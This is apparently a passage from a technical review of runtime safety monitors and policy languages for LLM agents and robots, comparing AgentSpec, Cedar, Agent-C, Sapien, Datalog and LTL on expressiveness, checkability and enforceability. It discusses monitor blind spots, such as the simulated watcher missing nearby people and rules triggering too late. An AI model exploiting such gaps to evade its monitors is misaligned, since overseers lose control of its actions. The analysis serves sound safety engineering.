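Returning to a safe state, or rollback, is much harder for a robot than for software. A database can restore an earlier record, but a robot has to move its arm back, and it can't undo a spill or mend a broken glass.

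### Recovery tests with injected failures

Qin and colleagues tested this design only in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials for each method and deliberately introduced forbidden requests and failures. They also built imitations of RoboGuard and AutoRT, an earlier system that screens a robot's proposed tasks against a written "constitution".

All three methods caught 96.2% of the forbidden requests before execution. The differences came afterwards:

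| Measure | RoboGuard imitation | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries | 38.3% | 90.7% |
| Successful rollbacks | 0% | 53.3% |

The zeros follow from the design of the test, because the imitation had no watcher and no rollback. The 61.3% also largely reflects the design. The researchers chose the probability that the simulated watcher would notice a violation, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the setting and averaged 0.6, so the result is not a finding about real sensors. When they set the probability to 1, the watcher detected 96.4% of violations and the robot never continued unsafely.

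The watcher detected a person too close to the robot in only 24.8% of cases. By design, it checks for people in only one of four settings, the one for shared workspaces. It won't react if someone unexpectedly walks into an area set up for a robot working alone.

The monitor blocked no permitted requests, but Qin and colleagues point out that the distinction between permitted and forbidden requests was unusually clear in their simulation. They also simulated human approval at random, so the results don't show how well a real supervisor would judge requests.

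The rollback figure seems more informative because it reflects the difficulty of undoing a robot's actions. Some skills have nothing to reverse, and attempts to reverse the others can fail. Stopping the robot isn't always safe either. The design halts it if the monitor crashes, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge can cause failures when an operation can't wait.

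## What the languages can express and what can be checked

In Agent-C's tests, a shop's agent had to identify a customer before reading that customer's order. All the main rule languages can enforce this requirement, but they differ in how much of it an author has to write in other code, outside the rule itself. The more of the requirement that is in other code, the harder it is to check before the agent starts work.

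### One rule in six languages

The requirement has two parts. The agent must successfully identify a customer before it reads an order, and that customer must be the one who placed it. In the examples below, `find_user` looks up a customer by email and `read_order` returns an order's details. Only the Agent-C example is adapted from a published rule.

The AgentSpec rule itself contains neither part:

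```
rule @identify_first
trigger read_order
check !owner_identified
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The Python function behind `owner_identified` performs the whole check, as does the one behind `customer_owns_order` in the earlier rule against reading strangers' orders. The `owner_identified` function needs the shop's database but no separate record of calls, because Wang and colleagues pass the trajectory to every predicate.

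In Cedar, the match between customer and order is in the policy, but the sequence of calls is not:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"ReadOrder", resource)
when {
  context has customer &&
  context.customer == resource.owner
};
```

As with the refund policy, another program has to supply the customer's identity, and here it also has to supply the order's owner. Cedar's decisions can therefore change when an application updates its data. In one example from Cutler and colleagues, a user shares a to-do list with a team of interns. The application adds the team to the list's readers, and an intern can then open the list without any change to the policy.

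The Agent-C rule, shortened here from the earlier version, contains both parts:

```
Before(read_order(id=o), True,
       f: find_user(email=any),
       output(f) != error && owner(o) == output(f))
```

Agent-C keeps the record of calls itself and needs outside code only for `owner`.

A Sapien policy describes all the runs it permits:

```
(find_user@lookups)+ . read_order(id=PREDICATE(is_theirs))*
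```

```python
def is_theirs(value):
    return any(value in orders_in(c.result) for c in lookups)
```

Here the expression specifies the sequence, and Python code checks the match. `orders_in` lists the order numbers in a lookup's result, or nothing if the lookup failed. Sapien refuses any call that the expression leaves out, so this policy would also stop the agent from searching for a product. To cover the whole shop, the policy would have to include every other permitted call.

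In Datalog, one line is enough:

```
Allow(x) :- ReadOrder(x, o), Owner(o, c), FoundUser(y, c).
```

The rule allows event `x` to read order `o` if customer `c` owns the order and some event `y` found that customer in a lookup. It needs no "before" operator because the monitor has facts only about lookups that have already happened. Code outside the rule has to record each successful lookup as a `FoundUser` fact and get the `Owner` facts from the database.

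LTL expresses the sequence most briefly:

$$\neg\text{read order}\;W\;\text{customer identified}$$

But this formula would let the agent identify Sofia and then read a stranger's order. Facts in LTL are only true or false, so a formula can't compare two names. The author could write a separate formula for every order, which is impractical in a busy shop, or have a program work out whether the agent has identified the order's owner:

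$$G(\text{read order} \to \text{owner identified})$$

This has the same weakness as the AgentSpec rule, since all the work is in the program that computes the fact.

Agent-C comes closest to stating the whole requirement in the rule, but it is awkward for longer sequences. Suppose a refund requires a confirmation, and an identification must come before that confirmation. An author might join two rules, one requiring a confirmation before every refund and one requiring an identification before every confirmation. As Kamath and colleagues point out in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, such a combination is too strict. It would block an unidentified visitor from confirming a newsletter subscription, even if nobody wants a refund. LTL avoids this by placing one operator inside another:

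$$\neg\text{refund}\;W\;\big(\text{identify} \wedge (\neg\text{refund}\;W\;\text{confirm})\big)$$

### Checking during a run and before it

Let $\Pi(\tau, a)$ be true if a policy permits action $a$ after trajectory $\tau$. During a run, the monitor knows both $\tau$ and $a$ and has to compute a single value. A check before the run has to cover every trajectory that could occur. For stateful rules, the comparison that Progent and Cedar make between new and old policies becomes a search for some $\tau$ and $a$ such that

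$$\Pi_{\text{new}}(\tau, a) \wedge \neg\Pi_{\text{old}}(\tau, a)$$

Any method that can compare what two policies permit can also detect a policy that blocks everything, by comparing it with one that refuses every call.

| Language | Does the policy permit this call? | Does it block everything? | Does one policy permit more than another? | Source or argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Yes or no, if the predicates finish | No general method | No general method | Wang and colleagues write predicates in Python |
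| Cedar | Always an answer | Always an answer, for single requests | Always an answer, for single requests | Cutler and colleagues translate policies exactly for a solver |
| Agent-C | Usually an answer | Sometimes an answer | Sometimes an answer | Formulas in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* combine quantifiers, arithmetic and strings |
| Sapien | Yes or no, if the predicates finish | An answer for the sequence of calls only | An answer for the sequence of calls only | Regular expressions become finite automata, but Tiffany and colleagues write predicates in Python |
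| Datalog | Always an answer | Always an answer without negation | No general method with recursion | A finite set of facts has finitely many consequences, but recursive rules can encode grammars |
| LTL | Always an answer, given the facts | Always an answer | Always an answer | Every formula has an automaton with finitely many states |

A Sapien policy with a hole for later instructions isn't even complete before the run, so its full effect can't be checked in advance.

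The difference between the languages appears when two rules contradict each other. Suppose one employee requires the agent to look up a customer before reading an order. Another, worried about agents browsing customer profiles, requires it to read an order before looking up a customer. Neither call can come first, so the agent can never make either.

An LTL tool can detect this by adding the requirement that the agent read an order at some point, translating everything into an automaton and finding that it accepts no run.

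Agent-C's solver may not detect the conflict between a rule that every read needs an earlier lookup and a rule that every lookup needs an earlier read. An agent that makes neither call obeys both rules, so the author has to add an `Exists` rule that requires a read to expose the conflict. The solver might then follow the chain of earlier reads and lookups indefinitely, because the rules don't fix the step at which the first read occurs. Proving the conflict would need induction, which solvers such as Z3 often can't do unaided. The problem is easy to catch during a run, because a read proposed at step 0 has no earlier step and fails at once.

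Cedar's solver would miss the contradiction. One policy would permit reading when `context.identified` is true, and the other would permit lookups when `context.order_read` is true. The solver would correctly report that each policy permits some requests. It has no information about the surrounding program, which can never set either field to true.

Some conflicts between robot rules arise only in some situations. Suppose a household robot must never leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and must leave the kitchen in the step after a smoke alarm sounds. The robot can obey both rules if the alarm never sounds. But if it sounds while the robot is cooking, the robot would have to switch off the stove and leave in one action. Never cooking is the only way to guarantee that it obeys both rules. LTL tools can find such conflicts by treating the alarm as an opponent's move, though this takes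 much more computation than checking whether the rules can ever hold together.

### Why some comparisons are impossible

Consider this AgentSpec predicate, in which `program` is any piece of software:

```python
def has_finished(user_input, trajectory):
    return run(program, steps=len(trajectory)).finished
```

Each check ends quickly, because the function runs the software for only as many steps as there are entries in the trajectory. A rule with this condition can fire in a long enough run only if the software eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will finish. So no general method can determine whether an AgentSpec rule can ever fire, even if every check during a run gives an answer. The same applies to Sapien's predicates.

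Replacing Python with a smaller language doesn't necessarily solve the problem. These two Datalog rules find routes through a graph with some number of `Open` links followed by equally many `Close` links:

```
Balanced(x, y) :- Open(x, z), Close(z, y).
Balanced(x, y) :- Open(x, z), Balanced(z, w), Close(w, y).
```

Recursive Datalog rules can encode any context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested brackets in programming languages. Two such sets of rules give the same results on every graph exactly when their grammars generate the same sequences. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars, so none can decide equivalence for every pair of recursive Datalog programs.

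Some recursive policies avoid this difficulty. An algorithm can compare two policies, though possibly very slowly, if their rules don't use "not" and every derived fact describes a single event, as `Tainted(x)` and `HasSecret(x)` do in FORGE's rules against leaks. An algorithm can also compare rules without recursion or negation, such as the `Allow` rule for reading orders. Unrestricted negation makes comparison undecidable even without recursion, so writing permissions directly has some advantage over denying whatever the rules don't allow.

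Agent-C has a different difficulty because its conditions can add and multiply whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every equation built this way whether it has a whole-number solution. Cedar's limits on multiplication and loops avoid these problems and probably also help it run quickly. Cutler and colleagues found that in three sample applications, Cedar made decisions 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, a popular permission language based on Datalog.

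### Tests and partial checks

Most real predicates are much simpler than `has_finished`. Software can also find some mistakes in rules without understanding the predicates. A tool for AgentSpec could treat each predicate as an unknown true-or-false value. If one rule for `pour` ends the task and another makes the robot put the mug down, the tool could warn that both might fire on the same call. They can't both fire if one requires a predicate to be true and the other requires it to be false.

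A tool could check a Sapien policy by ignoring the predicates and looking only at the sequences the expression permits. Predicates can only narrow what the expression allows, so if the expression never permits `send_money`, neither does the policy. Finding that the expression does permit `send_money` is less useful, because a predicate might still refuse every payment. Cedar's validator does a partial check of this kind without a solver, warning the author if it can tell from the data types that a policy's condition is always false.

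Developers can also run two policies on the same recorded trajectories. If the results differ, the policies aren't equivalent, but matching results don't prove that the policies would agree on other trajectories. For short runs, a program can try every case. Ten tools and six calls give a manageable million possible sequences. If each tool also has ten possible arguments, there are a trillion, and the program would still miss a violation that needs a seventh call. The two contradictory shop rules, however, would fail in the first test in which an agent tried to read an order.

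### What a monitor can enforce

Even a rule that passes every check may require something a monitor can't bring about. Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. They can't predict what the program will do next or observe what it would have done in another run. His result, that they can enforce only safety properties, rests on two conditions that Basin (2012) summarises. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and a compliant run must have nothing bad happen at any point. The rule about identifying customers meets both conditions, as do rules that depend on earlier access, which Basin gives as an example.

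Preventing leaks fails the first condition if taken literally. A secret influenced an email if the email would have been different had the secret been different, and a single run can't show this. FORGE therefore enforces a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless emails.

A monitor may still be unable to enforce a rule that meets both conditions, because it must also control the event that would break the rule. "Bob must have his money by Friday" is a safety property, but the agent can break it by doing nothing. Stopping the agent wouldn't help, and the monitor can't keep the deadline from passing.

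Replacing an action doesn't necessarily extend what a monitor can enforce. Schneider notes that substituting an acceptable step for a forbidden one is "not materially different" from ending the run. The corrective actions in AgentSpec and the replacement calls in Agent-C therefore prevent the same kinds of violation as stopping would, but let the agent continue its task.

A monitor can do more if it can also hold actions back and insert new ones. Computer scientists call such a monitor an edit automaton and have proved that it can enforce a larger class, known as infinite renewal properties. For an endless run $\sigma$, a property $P$ belongs to this class if

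$$\sigma \in P \iff \text{infinitely many finite beginnings of } \sigma \text{ are in } P$$

This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. Suppose a shop requires a log entry after every email to a customer. The monitor can hold each email until the agent writes the entry and then release both, so an email without an entry is never sent.

The monitor can hold an email because the agent needs nothing back from that action. Holding the action would not work for a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. If the monitor held the request to open a file until the agent asked to close it, the agent could never read the file. Inserting a call to close the file at the end of the task would work better, if the monitor knows which call to make.

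Monitors still can't enforce some liveness properties. In a finer classification, the limit of what they can enforce is response properties, which require something good to keep happening, such as a robot repeatedly returning to its charger. A monitor can't in general enforce a requirement that the robot eventually reach the charger and stay there for good. However long the robot has stayed, it might still leave, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it is holding. It could keep the robot at the charger from the start, but this would prevent acceptable runs in which the robot does some work first.

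Gallay and Falcone (2021), in *Decentralized LTL Enforcement*, define what a good correction should look like. The result must not break the rule (soundness), the monitor must change an event only when it would otherwise cause a violation (transparency), and the change must be as small as possible (optimality). Transparency, for instance, means that

$$E(i)\cdot\sigma \notin \text{bad}(\varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; E(i\cdot\sigma) = E(i)\cdot\sigma$$

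where $E(i)$ is the monitor's output so far, $\sigma$ is the next event and $\text{bad}(\varphi)$ is the set of beginnings that no continuation can bring into line with formula $\varphi$. RoboGuard's published algorithm isn't optimal in this sense, because it also drops the harmless parts of a rejected plan.

A monitor that returns feedback to the model blocks one action and lets the agent continue. A language model can read the refusal and try something else, whereas an ordinary program might crash if a call it relied on didn't happen. The feedback helps the agent finish its task but doesn't let the monitor guarantee more, because the model may never take a required action. A monitor with a verified plan, such as one from Soteria, could guarantee more if it carried out the missing steps itself.

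### Stopping a robot that is already moving

If a run obeys a safety property, so does every initial part of that run. Stopping software early therefore can't break such a rule, as long as the rule covers only the software's own actions. A robot's surroundings, however, keep changing after its last command. A pan keeps heating, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, so the monitor has to treat stopping as another action with consequences.

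Gallay and Falcone assume that the system produces no new event until the monitor has dealt with the last one, and that the monitor can correct an event by changing which facts are true. The first assumption holds for an agent waiting for a tool's result, but not for a robot near a falling glass, which keeps falling while the monitor deals with an earlier event. The second can fail for robots too, because changing a value in the monitor's records doesn't make a person leave a doorway.

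A monitor for a moving robot also has to act early enough. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2b$. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this is 40 metres. AgentSpec's published collision rule triggers when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres. If that vehicle were stationary, a car braking instantly at the same deceleration could stop in time only from 36 km/h or less. The rule adjusts the planner's settings and isn't the car's only protection, but the same rule written with `stop` would often trigger too late.

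Control engineers deal with this by calculating the states from which the robot can remain safe. Let $V$ be the largest set for which

$$V = \{\,s \in \text{Safe} : \exists a\;\forall s' \in \text{Next}(s,a):\; s' \in V\,\}$$

Here $\text{Next}(s,a)$ contains every state that action $a$ might lead to from state $s$. A state belongs to $V$ if it is safe and some action, such as braking or moving out of someone's way, is certain to keep the robot in $V$. The monitor permits an action only if all its possible results are in $V$. In simulations, Yüksel and Aksaray apply a similar idea to check that a robot can still reach its charger. The guarantee depends on $\text{Next}$ including everything that can really happen, such as a wet floor doubling the braking distance.

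### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general account of agent policies. They call the trajectory a path and define each policy $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

A policy takes four inputs and returns the probability that a proposed action would violate it. The inputs are the agent's identity and registered details ($A$), its path so far ($P_i$), the action it proposes ($s^*$), and a record shared by all of an organisation's agents ($\Sigma$). A list of permitted tools uses only $A$ and the type of action. A prompt doesn't count as a policy, because it only makes bad paths less likely.

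The shared record matters when no single agent's path shows the problem. In one example, a financial firm must keep its advisory and trading work apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a monitor with information about both can find the violation.

The combined score is less convincing. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action violates at least one policy as

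$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

They say the combined score doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies, but it does if the policies overlap. Two copies of a policy that gives 0.5 produce a score of 0.75, although the risk hasn't changed. Some inputs also aren't really probabilities. For example, their policy against leaks divides the sensitivity level of the data an agent has accessed by the maximum level, so level 3 of 5 gives 0.6. They present the account as conceptual and report no experiments.

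Restricting an agent's access can enforce some policies that depend on earlier steps. For example, a company that gives an agent no email tool ensures that it never emails outsiders after reading customer records. This also blocks harmless emails, but the rule holds in every run. The paper's central claim, that such policies can be enforced only at runtime and never by restricting access, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

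Changing the tools can remove the need to track earlier calls. A shop could replace `find_user` and `read_order` with one tool that takes an email address and an order number, and returns the order only if the two match. The tool still checks this at runtime, but it needs only the current call.

A developer can also fix the sequence of steps in advance. According to Tiffany and colleagues, a system called CaMeL uses policies that have a fixed control flow and carry out the task themselves. If a program has verified such a sequence, no monitor has to enforce its order. Soteria still needs a monitor because its agent may depart from the verified plan.

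Suppose an agent chooses each step freely and proposes the same call after two different sequences of steps, only one of which makes the call legitimate. A check that ignores the earlier steps must give the same answer both times, so it either blocks the legitimate call or permits the violation. Avoiding both errors requires some way to distinguish the two cases during the run.

It doesn't have to store the whole path, though. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values, such as whether a person has approved an action and how sensitive the accessed data is, and say this is enough for all eight of their example policies. The sequence part of the shop's rule needs only one bit, as a standard way of rewriting LTL formulas shows:

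$$\neg r\;W\;d \;\equiv\; d \vee \big(\neg r \wedge X(\neg r\;W\;d)\big)$$

Here $r$ means that the agent reads an order, and $d$ means that it has identified a customer. At each step, either the agent has met the requirement or the same formula applies again at the next step. Matching customers to orders takes more memory, because the monitor must store which customers the agent has identified.

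The claim also concerns only enforcement. An LTL tool can find the contradiction between the two shop rules before any agent runs, even though both rules depend on earlier steps. A check at the start of a task may not be enough even for a simple rule. Kaptein and colleagues list permitted working hours among the policies that a monitor can evaluate before the task, but an agent that starts a minute before the permitted hours end may still be working an hour later.
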